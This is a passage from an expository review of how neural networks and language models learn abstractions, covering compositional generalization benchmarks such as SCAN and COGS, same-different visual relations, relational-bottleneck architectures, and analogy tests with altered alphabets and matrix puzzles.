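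The researchers saved a copy of T5 after every 1,000 steps on task A, then fine-tuned and tested each copy on B. Accuracy on unseen sentences from A reached 90% of its final level 48,000 steps before accuracy on B did. They call this pattern "memorize-then-abstract". "Memorize" slightly overstates the first stage, because the network was doing more than recalling sentences if it could handle new ones from A. It may already have had the rule in a form that worked only with A's words. The result does show that a network's accuracy on its training task can come close to its final level long before the network has learned what will transfer.

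Transfer also seems to depend on a small part of the network. T5-Base has 432 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. An and colleagues disabled them one at a time and found about a dozen, mostly in the middle layers, that mattered much more for the test sentences than for B's training sentences. Keeping the 36 highest-ranked heads fixed during fine-tuning raised accuracy from 92.8% to 96.6%, while fixing 36 random heads made no real difference (92.9%). These results are for only one of the three sets of new words. The experiments locate part of what transferred, but determining its form requires methods for reading a network's internal representations.

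### SCAN, COGS and the recombination of known parts

The transfer experiment grew out of research on compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of known parts. For example, someone who knows "walk twice" and learns the verb "jump" also understands "jump twice". In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested recurrent networks trained from scratch for this ability. They used SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to turn into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP.

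The best network trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands at least 24, the best score was 20.8%. In the test closest to the "jump" example, the training data included every kind of command with "walk", "run" and "look", but "jump" only by itself. The best score on commands such as "jump twice" was 1.2%.

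Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules. An error on a similar test, with "turn left", supports this conclusion better than the low scores do. Accuracy on that test was about 90%, but a network that could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" failed on "jump right and turn left". A learner that had the rule in the ordinary sense would be unlikely to get the longer command right and the shorter one wrong.

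Kim and Linzen built COGS to bring such tests closer to real language. Small transformers and recurrent networks, again trained from scratch, scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on sentences that required recombination. The 21 types of recombination are either lexical or structural. In the lexical types, a known word appears in a known structure where it has not appeared before. For example, "hedgehog" is an object in the test sentence but was only a subject in training. In the structural types, the structure is new, and accuracy was at or near zero. An and colleagues drew both of their tests from the structural group.

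Pretraining raises scores on both datasets. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, compared networks of T5-Base size that differed in what they had trained on before:

| Earlier training | SCAN (%) | COGS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 43.3 | 32.3 |
| Mostly English text | 65.2 | 83.3 |
| Text in 101 languages | 56.1 | 83.4 |
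| Mostly program code | 66.4 | 82.6 |
| Protein sequences | 32.5 | 16.1 |

A smaller model pretrained only to translate German into French also improved on COGS, from 62.7% to 83.4%, although COGS is in English. Knowledge of English words therefore can't explain the whole benefit of pretraining.

But the COGS averages overstate how well the models generalize. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), 18 of the 21 types are lexical and three are structural. A network that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 85.7%, and none of Orhan's models scored above 84.6%. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates, which is much easier than grasping a new structure.

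Familiar words inflate the scores of pretrained models too. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, pointed out that a word that COGS withholds from a role during training may have appeared in that role many times during pretraining. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, replaced such words with meaningless strings in parts of three datasets. Accuracy fell sharply for pretrained models but not for networks trained from scratch.

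Low scores need the same caution. *ReCOGS* (2023) traces much of the failure on COGS to details of how the formulas are written that have nothing to do with meaning. Sun and colleagues ranked six kinds of model on 18 versions of four datasets, all meant to measure compositional generalization. The average correlation between two rankings was only 0.22, so a score on one of these datasets is weak evidence about the general ability.

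### Does pretraining give the ability to abstract?

The pretrained networks transferred to the new symbols, and the randomly initialized ones barely did. An and colleagues conclude that broad pretraining is critical for the ability to abstract. The scores don't establish this, because pretraining could have produced them in ways other than teaching the networks to abstract.

Practice alone does not explain the gain from training on task A. The networks practised the contrast task, C, just as much and gained nothing, and the random networks had the same practice on A. But the amount of practice does limit what the result means. With 100,000 steps of eight examples each, a network went through task A about 23 times, so it did not learn the rule from a few examples, as a person might.

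The contrast task, C, is an imperfect control because it teaches the network to write formulas backwards, which could hurt its performance when B requires them forwards. In the translation experiment, practice on C lowered GPT-2's score from 16.4 to 11.6. C may therefore have had almost no effect in the grammar experiment because a general benefit of practice and the harm from reversed formulas cancelled out. A task whose rules neither match nor contradict those of B would have been a better control. But the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly in both models, so a general benefit probably doesn't account for most of the 53-point gain.

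A more serious objection is that pretrained weights are easier to train, whatever they contain. The contrast task can't rule this out, because it compares A and C within the pretrained networks. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that changing ordinary training settings can raise the accuracy of transformers on COGS from 35% to 81% without any pretraining. Training the original network for longer brought it to 65%. Kim and Linzen had stopped training when the loss on ordinary sentences, a measure of the network's error, stopped falling, but accuracy on the recombined sentences was often still rising at that point.

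An and colleagues used a similar stopping rule when they fine-tuned on B, to keep the networks from forgetting A. They also list a single learning rate for the grammar task, ten times lower than the one Csordás and colleagues used on COGS. Such a low rate is common for fine-tuning but may work poorly for a randomly initialized network. In Orhan's tests, T5 did poorly without pretraining. When trained from scratch, the version with 3 billion weights did worse than the one with 220 million (15.5% against 32.3% on COGS), and a network with only 74 million weights did better than either.

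There is evidence on the other side. Pretraining on proteins lowered Orhan's scores, so starting from trained weights does not help in itself, although he had to replace those models' vocabulary and teach them the new words from scratch. The random networks in the transfer experiment had no trouble learning A. And a network could score the 81% that Csordás and colleagues reached and still fail on every structural type, which is the kind that An and colleagues tested. Better settings would probably narrow the gap between pretrained and random networks, but it is hard to say by how much, because nobody seems to have tested a well-tuned random network with the three procedures.

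I think the most serious objection is that a model pretrained on a large amount of English may have learned the relevant structures long before it was trained on task A. The input grammar imitates English, in which clauses nest and phrases attach to subjects as well as objects. Training on A might then only teach the model to write these structures in the required notation. The contrast task doesn't rule this out, because a pretrained model may handle the forward order more easily than the reversed one. The random networks had no exposure to English, so this objection also predicts their failure.

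On this account, pretraining supplied the abstraction itself, whereas An and colleagues have in mind a better ability to form new ones. The random word lists make the task harder for a model that relies on familiar words, but they keep the English-like structure. A test with a grammar unlike any human or programming language would distinguish the two explanations much better. Another option is to pretrain on simple artificial data, where a researcher knows every structure the network has seen.

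The experiment shows that some pretrained networks can reuse a structure with words they had never seen in that structure. A network that had only stored word patterns from A could not do this. An and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two pretrained models and did not measure how strong the ability is.

### Newer models and newer tests

High scores on SCAN and COGS are no longer rare, but most of them are weak evidence about the effects of broad pretraining. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many of the methods with near-perfect accuracy either generate extra training data or change the architecture drastically. A specialized system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reached 99.59% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars and none of SCAN's own examples. The system transfers impressively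 to new symbols, but it receives a specification of the new grammar and does not have to infer it. Ordinary transformers trained on SCAN itself still failed on longer commands and new templates.

Training on many related tasks has not solved the structural cases in COGS by itself. In 2023, Lake and Baroni used meta-learning to train a small transformer that scored above 99% on the lexical types in COGS and 0% on the structural ones. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) cites this result and argues, using a programming language that mimics what transformers can compute, that the architecture should be able to handle the structural cases and that the difficulty lies in learning them.

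Researchers have responded with a harder test, SLOG, which has 17 structural types, including questions and relative clauses that never appear in its training data. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* treats SLOG as the current standard. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) also recommends SLOG, partly because SLOG adopts the corrections from *ReCOGS*. Researchers still use the older datasets. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses SCAN and COGS to compare fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

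For large general-purpose models, the evidence comes mostly from other tests. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) tests models by having them write down the rules behind a dataset. It scores the rules for correctness and for compression, since a rule should be simpler than the data it generates. Models that reason step by step before answering generally did better, but in most settings their rules still fell short. Claude 3.7 tended to write compact rules with many errors, while Gemini 2.5 and o3-mini made fewer errors but compressed less. All of these models date from around early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

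*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tested newer models on medical questions that require several facts in a chain. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro levelled off or fell as the chains grew longer. A much smaller model, trained on shorter chains from the same field, did best on the longest ones, with 89.33% accuracy. The small model had the advantage of specializing in the subject, and a large model may fail on a long chain because it lacks one of the facts rather than because it can't combine them.

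Scale seems to help under some conditions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which larger models and more data led to success on unseen combinations, provided the training data covered enough of the possibilities. It also cites work in which such coverage was not enough. Most of these studies used small, tightly controlled settings. In vision, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on more varied combinations enabled networks to handle new ones, but training on more images of the same kind did not.

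Published SCAN or COGS scores for the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find and would be hard to interpret. Both datasets, including their rules and answers, have been public for years, so a current model's pretraining data may include them. A fairer test would use a new grammar and new words for each run, and compare the model's accuracy after practice on A with that after practice on C.

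## Relations between objects, such as same and different

A relational abstraction does not depend on what the objects are. Two identical shoes are the same, and so are two identical squiggles that nobody has seen before. Judging whether two objects are the same or different takes only one comparison, and even three-month-old infants and honeybees can learn to do it.

Judging whether two objects are the same or different is a hard case for a neural network because pictures of matching objects have no visual feature in common. If the training pictures contain ten objects, there are 10 matching pairs and 45 mismatched ones. A network can classify every training picture correctly by memorizing these 55 answers, none of which applies to a new object.

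### Training from scratch, ImageNet and CLIP

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to sort pictures into "same" and "different". Each picture showed two objects at random positions on a white background, and matching objects were identical down to the pixel. The objects came from four sets:

- squiggles, which are randomly generated closed outlines
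- handwritten characters
- shapes with colours and textures
- photographs of real objects

Each set had 1,600 objects. The researchers used 1,200 for training, 300 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test, so the test objects were always new. They then trained each network on 6,400 pictures from one set and tested it on all four.

One network, ResNet-50, is convolutional and has 23 million weights. It combines neighbouring patches first and can compare distant ones only in its later layers. The other, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer with 86 million weights that can compare any two patches starting in its first layer. Each came in three versions. The first started from random weights. The second was pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, 1.2 million for ResNet-50 and 14 million for ViT-B/16. The third was pretrained with CLIP, which matches 400 million images with their captions.

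The table gives accuracy in percent after training on squiggles. Guessing gives 50%.

| Network | Pretraining | New squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 48.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 84.8 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 51.7 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 95.4 | 65.8 | 57.6 | 60.5 |
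| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |

The networks without pretraining memorized the training squiggles and failed on new ones. Those pretrained on ImageNet did well on new squiggles but not on other kinds of object. Only the networks with CLIP pretraining scored highly on every kind of object, and the transformer gained more from it than the ResNet did. Tartaglini and colleagues searched for good training settings separately for each combination of network and pretraining, so poor settings are less likely to explain these results than those of An and colleagues' experiment with artificial grammars.

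The scores are medians of five runs, so they don't reflect that one of the five runs of the best network generalized much worse than the others.

Training from scratch did better on the other image sets. A ResNet trained from random weights on coloured shapes scored 82.6% on new shapes. It also scored 82.9% on photographs and 69.3% on characters, neither of which it had seen, but only 51.2% on squiggles. So a network can learn a partly transferable version of the relation from 6,400 pictures without pretraining, provided that the objects have more than an outline to compare.

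### Why the training images changed the result

With CLIP pretraining held fixed, the transformer's results still depended heavily on which pictures it was fine-tuned on:

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

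Photographs were poor training material, even though they resemble the pretraining data most. This is probably because two photographed objects usually differ in colour and texture as well as shape, so a network can get the right answer without comparing shapes. Squiggles differ only in outline, so a network trained on them has to compare shapes.

To test this explanation, the researchers used pairs of shapes that matched in some features but not in others. A transformer trained from scratch on coloured shapes answered "same" for 86% of pairs that shared only their colour. The CLIP transformer relied less on colour alone, but after fine-tuning on the same coloured shapes it still answered "same" for 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture but differed in outline. When it was fine-tuned on plain grey shapes instead, it answered "same" for only 2% of those pairs.

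Part of the failure comes from a badly placed threshold between "same" and "different". After fine-tuning on photographs, the CLIP transformer got 68.0% of the character pictures right, but it gave a random "same" picture a higher "same" score than a random "different" picture about 93% of the time. For squiggles it did so only 63% of the time, so the scores themselves separated the two kinds of picture poorly.

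For the ImageNet transformer, however, squiggles were among the worst training images. After fine-tuning on them, it averaged 59.3% on the other image sets, which in this comparison included grey versions of the shapes and photographs. After fine-tuning on plain grey shapes instead, the same network averaged 91.4%, including 88.0% on characters and 97.5% on photographs, though only 57.7% on squiggles. So with suitable fine-tuning, a network pretrained on 14 million labelled photographs achieved much of what CLIP did with 400 million captioned images.

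CLIP's training set is larger than ImageNet, but its images are also more varied, and its captions contain phrases such as "two of", which may teach a network something about sameness directly. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

### What the best network treats as the same

The best networks learned a broader "same" relation than the pixel-for-pixel match they were trained on. Tartaglini and colleagues tested the fine-tuned CLIP transformers on 1,024 realistic images of objects on a table. Lighting and rotation ensured that no two objects matched pixel for pixel, so a network that only checked whether pixels were equal would have failed. Without further training, the transformers' median accuracy was 80–90%.

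The same tolerance caused errors on pictures of rectangles that differed slightly in size or proportions, where the transformer fine-tuned on squiggles almost always answered "same". It seems to have learned a graded version of the relation, in which it computes how similar two objects are and answers "same" above some threshold.

It also treated mirror images as matches. When the "different" pictures showed a character next to its own reflection, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 51.6%. Developers often flip images at random during pretraining so that a network learns to ignore the direction an object faces, and this may have carried over to the comparison task. If so, pretraining helped the network compare objects but also unintentionally determined which differences it counted.

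### Geometric regularity in people and networks

*Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Campbell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the figures that are easy or hard for people are also easy or hard for neural networks, whereas same-different tests measure accuracy. It compared CLIP and DINOv2 with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. DINOv2 is a transformer with a billion weights that was pretrained on 142 million unlabeled images. None of the three networks was trained on the tasks. For each network, the researchers measured the distances between its embeddings of the images. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes to represent an image.

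The tasks came from earlier studies that had found three effects in people.

People memorized a figure for as long as they liked and then picked it out of a set of six. They took longer over figures that need a longer drawing program. Embedding distances predicted how long people took to choose about as well as program length did. This was also true of the small ResNet's distances, so the match is not specific to large-scale pretraining. Only DINOv2's distances were significantly related to memorizing time, and program length predicted it better. The high overall fit of the statistical models is also misleading. The model with CLIP's distances explained 80% of the variance in memorizing time, but the control variables accounted for that fit, since the distances contributed nothing detectable.

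People saw six four-sided figures. Five had the same shape in different sizes and orientations, and the sixth had one corner out of place. People found the odd one more easily when the shape was regular, such as a square, than when it had no equal sides or right angles. Baboons show no such trend. Campbell and colleagues tested neural networks by taking the figure whose embedding lay farthest from the others as the network's answer. CLIP and DINOv2 made more errors as the shapes became less regular, as people do, while the ResNet's errors resembled those of baboons.

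People saw a few examples of a figure built from lines and circles, then judged whether new figures belonged to the same category. Members and non-members had identical components in different arrangements, so only the relations between the parts distinguished them. People were right 91% of the time, CLIP 70%, DINOv2 66% and the ResNet 64%. This task tests relations most directly, and the large networks, CLIP and DINOv2, did only slightly better on it than the small ResNet.

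The regularity result has drawn interest because an earlier study had explained the human pattern with a symbolic model that uses an explicit list of properties, such as parallel sides and right angles. The large networks' errors show that the pattern can arise without a built-in list, but not that the networks represent these properties in any form. A square, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn, so its rotated copies may have more similar embeddings, which would make a displaced corner stand out.

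The pattern does not require broad pretraining. In *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, Campbell and Cohen (2024) reproduced it with a small network that was trained only on the four-sided figures and had to base its answers on the distance between embeddings. A more standard network, trained on the same figures with a method called SimCLR, behaved like the baboons. Because a symbolic model, a huge pretrained network and a small specialized one can all have the human preference, researchers cannot identify the mechanism from the preference alone.

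### Building the comparison into the network

The small network in Campbell and Cohen's study belongs to a family of networks that offers the main alternative to pretraining. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, argue that a network learns relations quickly if its architecture passes on only information about relations. An encoder turns each object into a list of numbers. The network compares the lists, and the part that makes the decision receives only the results.

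The usual comparison is the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In symbols, the relation between objects *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* is

*r*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) = φ(*xᵢ*) · φ(*xⱼ*),

where φ is the encoder.

Take the sequence dog, cat, dog, and suppose that the encoder gives (1, 0) for the dog and (0, 1) for the cat. The inner product of the dog with itself is 1, and that of the dog with the cat is 0. All the comparisons together make this matrix:

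| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Second** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Third** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a second sequence, plane, car, plane, the plane is (0.6, 0.8) and the car is (0.8, −0.6). The plane with itself gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the plane with the car gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The matrix is the same as for the first sequence, although the lists are different. The deciding part therefore can't distinguish dogs from planes, and whatever it has learned about the first sequence applies to the second without further training. A sequence such as dog, cat, cat gives a different matrix.

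Webb and colleagues describe three architectures that work this way. CoRelNet passes on the whole matrix. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) processes objects one at a time, storing each object's appearance in one memory column and an abstract code in another. It uses the first column only to find matches and passes only the second to its controller. The Abstractor builds the same separation into a transformer. It also uses two encoders, one for each side of the comparison, because a plain inner product is the same in both directions, so it can't represent "larger than".

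According to Webb and colleagues, the ESBN can learn a relational pattern from as few as four examples, while standard networks need thousands and young children typically need fewer than about 20. Networks with a similar memory but no separation between the columns needed roughly ten times as much training data as the ESBN. In one test, the researchers trained the networks on five of 100 objects and tested them on the other 95. The ESBN generalized well, but a transformer and several other networks did not. When the training data included all the objects, most of the other networks did well too, as one would expect if they had learned about the particular objects.

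### How the savings compare with pretraining

Built-in structure is most convincing as an account of human learning. Infants need fewer than ten examples to generalize "same" and "different", according to Tartaglini and colleagues, whose best network needed 6,400 pictures on top of 400 million captioned images. CLIP is therefore a poor model of how a learner with limited experience acquires the relation, while the bottleneck is a plausible one. But infants have months of visual experience before the experiment, so those few examples are not their whole training either.

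The ESBN's four examples can't be compared directly with CLIP's 400 million images, because CLIP is pretrained once and then used for many tasks, most of which have nothing to do with sameness. The ESBN learns only one pattern from its examples, and its designers already knew that the answer depended on comparisons. Webb and colleagues write that the approach promises an advantage when the relations between the objects contain everything needed for the answer. A network that discards the objects can't also identify them, and the researchers suggest that a more graded bottleneck might better suit human reasoning, which also depends on content.

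The bottleneck also depends on the encoder to give matching objects similar lists. In the matrix above, the encoder gives both dogs identical lists. For two photographs of one shoe from different angles, it has to produce similar lists even though the pixels differ, and nothing in the comparison step teaches it how. Broad pretraining may help with this. Built-in comparisons also don't guarantee that a network will learn a larger rule. In Kumar and colleagues' tile game, CoRelNet did better on the metamers than on the rule-made boards.

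A third route needs neither a special architecture nor broad pretraining. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained small convolutional networks on ten kinds of same-different picture, each with its own type of shape. Ordinary training adjusts one set of weights to reduce the total error over all ten. The researchers instead used a form of meta-learning that looks for good starting weights θ. For each kind of picture *t*, the network takes a practice step on a few labelled examples,

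φ*ₜ* = θ − α∇*Lₜ*(θ),

where *Lₜ* is the error on that kind, ∇*Lₜ* is the direction in which the error grows fastest and α is the size of the step. Training then changes θ to reduce the error that remains after the step. Starting weights that suit only one type of shape do badly by this measure.

With ordinary training, the networks mostly stayed at 50% accuracy, even on new pictures of familiar kinds. With meta-learning on the same pictures, a network with six convolutional layers got almost everything right. Gupta and colleagues then left one kind of picture out of training at a time and tested the network on it. Accuracy was around 95% or higher for seven of the ten kinds, and lower, though above chance, for the other three (arrows, lines and scrambled shapes).

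The result undermines the idea that ordinary convolutional networks can't represent the relation, and it shows that the training method can matter as much as the data. However, the ordinary training may have been a weak baseline. It used a single learning rate, and Tartaglini and colleagues reached well above 50% accuracy with a larger convolutional network without pretraining, at least on coloured shapes. The meta-learned network also had the advantage of training on labelled examples before each test.

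### Relations in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, now do very well when the objects are clear. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) used a test from developmental psychology that goes one step beyond same and different. A model sees two sample pictures with the same made-up name. One might show a small, a large and a small circle, and the other a small, a large and a small triangle. The model must then choose which of two new pictures should get that name. One shows new objects in the same pattern, such as small, large and small squares, while the other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern.

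GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching pattern every time. Smaller models mostly chose the familiar objects: GPT-5.4-mini picked the pattern in 32% of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43%. When prompted to think step by step, they picked it in 83% and nearly 100% of trials, respectively. The low scores therefore reflect a preference more than an inability, and neither choice is strictly wrong given the made-up name. Young children also tend to choose by the objects at first and by the relation as they grow older.

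Minegishi and colleagues checked whether models were relying on one shortcut. In the original pictures, the samples and the correct choice each contained a single type of shape, while the wrong choice mixed two. Removing this difference changed the scores of the six models they retested by less than two percentage points. GPT-5.4's score fell to 82.5% on a harder relation, equality of number. The open models they tested also chose the pattern less often when colours and sizes varied slightly at random, although the changes were too small to turn a red shape into another colour or a small shape into a large one. One small model, Gemma-4-E4B, fell from about 75% to 50%, which suggests that its performance still depended on surface details.

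More complicated relations were harder, at least for earlier models. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) again used the figures built from lines and circles, asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and two other models to find the odd one out of six. The models' accuracy fell as the figures needed more construction steps, while people mainly slowed down. The models also tended to do worse on the concepts that took people longer (*r* = −0.73). The researchers conclude that the models can't inspect an image step by step as people do. The data fit that explanation, but the correlation could also arise if complicated figures were harder to see clearly. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) reports a related weakness in models of the same period. A person scored 100% at recognizing an object when it appeared again, while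 many of the models, especially smaller ones, did no better than chance.

Newer models still make errors on spatial relations, and *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) traces most of these errors to a step before the comparison. The test shows models computer-generated scenes of blocks and balls and asks, for example, whether a cube would fit through the gap between two other objects. In one picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, but the cube is much closer to the camera and would easily fit through the gap. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all said it would not fit, but all three said it would when they were also given a map of the scene from above.

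Dan built the test so that the flat picture suggests the right answer for exactly half the statements. The three models were right 76–86% of the time, and they were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the picture suggested the right answer. Two of the five relations inflate that difference, because their misleading cases are also harder for other reasons. Without those two relations, the difference is 7 to 29 points. When the models received the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation, they were right 99–100% of the time.

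These models can apply the relations almost perfectly once they have the layout, but they often fail to recover the layout from the picture. All three ran at a low reasoning setting. More reasoning reduced the errors on whether objects fit but did not eliminate them, and pretraining on more ordinary images might not either. When Dan placed objects at random, the flat picture gave the right answer for 82–99% of statements for four of the five relations, so a model that learns from such scenes would gain little from learning to recover the layout.

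## Analogies with familiar and unfamiliar symbols

Solving an analogy requires finding the relations in one case and rebuilding them in a second case made of different objects. For example, if "abc" becomes "abd", what does "ijk" become? Most people say "ijl", because the last letter of "abc" changed to its successor, the next letter in the alphabet. The answer "ijd" also fits, under the rule "replace the last letter with d", but that rule carries over a particular letter rather than a relation.

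Now suppose that the alphabet runs in this order:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

Suppose the alphabet is reordered so that v follows h and z follows f. If "qah" becomes "qav", then "wbf" becomes "wbz", because the last letter changes to its successor. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet by mistake will answer "wbg". A learner that grasps "next in the order" as a relation should solve such puzzles in both alphabets, while one that has only picked up familiar runs of letters should fail in the reordered one.

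Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy in a small domain where solving problems takes almost no background knowledge. Mitchell worked with him on Copycat, a program that solves them.

### Matrix puzzles and the RAVEN shortcut

Psychologists have long measured this kind of reasoning with Raven's Progressive Matrices. A puzzle is usually a 3 by 3 grid of figures with the last one missing. The figures follow rules along the rows or columns, such as "one more dot each time", and the solver picks the missing figure from a set of choices. People's scores are a good measure of how well they reason about new problems, which made the puzzles an attractive test for neural networks.

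Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, used a program to generate over a million such puzzles, enough to train a network from scratch. Their best network got about 63% of new puzzles right, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight choices. It got only about 17% right when the figures had features outside the range in the training puzzles, such as new sizes.

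RAVEN, a set of 70,000 puzzles that Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, added more varied layouts. But a solver could find the right answer without looking at the grid, because the program that made the wrong choices started from the correct figure and changed one feature at a time. For example, the correct figure might be a large black triangle, with two of the seven wrong choices changing its shape, two its size and three its colour. Of the eight choices, six are then triangles, six are large and five are black, so picking the most common shape, size and colour gives the large black triangle.

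Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, trained networks on the answer choices alone, and one scored above 90%. The researchers then rebuilt the choices so that every value was equally common. With two shapes, two sizes and two colours, for example, there are eight combinations, and each value appears in four of them. Networks trained only on these new choices did little better than chance.

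RAVEN is a clear case of a shortcut because the networks could not have memorized the answers. The test puzzles were new, which is the usual safeguard, but the scores still did not show whether the networks had used the rules. Researchers can apply Hu and colleagues' check to other tests by removing the part of the puzzle that contains the rule and seeing whether the score falls.

### GPT-3 and the students

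A network that has practised on a million matrix puzzles may have learned a great deal about matrix puzzles and little else. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore tested GPT-3 without training it on analogies or showing it solved ones. They turned Raven's figures into digits:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | ? |

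The answer is 6. In one version, GPT-3 had to write the answer itself, which rules out the RAVEN shortcut because there are no choices to compare. It still beat the average of 40 students, although the best student solved every problem. GPT-3's odds of being right (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 1.88 times the students' odds. The ratio was 6.27 in a version with answer choices, but the 1.88 figure is safer evidence.

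GPT-3 also beat the average of 57 students on letter-string puzzles, with odds of a correct answer 1.76 times theirs. Some puzzles changed the form of the second string, for example by doubling its letters ("iijjkkll") or reversing it ("lkji"). Others required applying the change from "abc" to "abd" to a series of words, such as "cold cool warm". GPT-3 did well on these too, and Webb and colleagues inferred that it had an abstract notion of succession that it could apply to both letters and temperatures.

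De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) reproduced the digit result with Mixtral-8x7B, whose weights are public, so the result does not depend on one company's model. Their replication, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, has the same main title as the original paper.

### Altered alphabets

GPT-3's training text contains the ordinary alphabet many times. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested more generally how much such familiarity matters. They created "counterfactual" tasks by changing a standard assumption of a familiar task, for example by using base 9 for arithmetic. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on the changed task as on the original. GPT-4 and the other models they tested did better than chance on most of the counterfactual tasks, but the researchers concluded that the models relied at least partly on behaviour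 specific to the usual conditions.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, rewrote letter-string puzzles with a shuffled alphabet and also spaced the letters two steps apart. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of puzzle.

*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) made the test more systematic by using 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, plus two made of symbols that are not letters. Averaged over these and the ordinary alphabet, people got 75% of the puzzles right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did worse with the altered ones and worst with symbols, though the symbol test had only 40 puzzles.

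The models did seem to understand the instructions. GPT-4 was almost always right when given an altered alphabet and asked which letter came before or after a particular one.

A larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), added puzzles in which the second string also changed form, and people's advantage shrank. With one such change, people got 36% right and GPT-3 got 33%. People also did much worse on these puzzles with symbols than with letters, so the evidence that strange alphabets don't affect people comes from the simplest puzzles.

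The same study altered the digit matrices in two ways. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed accuracy, which fell from 81% to 79% for GPT-4 and from 72% to 70% for people. Moving the empty cell away from the bottom right corner cut GPT-4's accuracy to 48%, while people scored 77%. GPT-4 correctly identified the empty cell's location in all nine positions tested, so the drop was not simply due to misreading the grid. A plausible reason is that the bottom right cell comes last in the text, so filling it is closer to the text continuation GPT-4 was trained on.

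Lewis and Mitchell also found a possible shortcut in an older set of story analogies. The solver reads a story and decides which of two others has the same causal structure. The correct choice often also resembled the original story sentence by sentence. When the researchers rewrote the correct choices to remove this likeness, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%, but with 18 stories the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The order of the answers had a clearer effect. GPT-4 was right every time when the correct story came first and 72% of the time when it came second, while people scored 78% in both orders.

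### Is the difficulty counting or analogy?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a shuffled alphabet tests an extra skill. A solver has to locate both h and v in an unfamiliar list to see that v is one step after h, and language models of the time were bad at counting through lists. A model could therefore fail the task without being bad at analogies.

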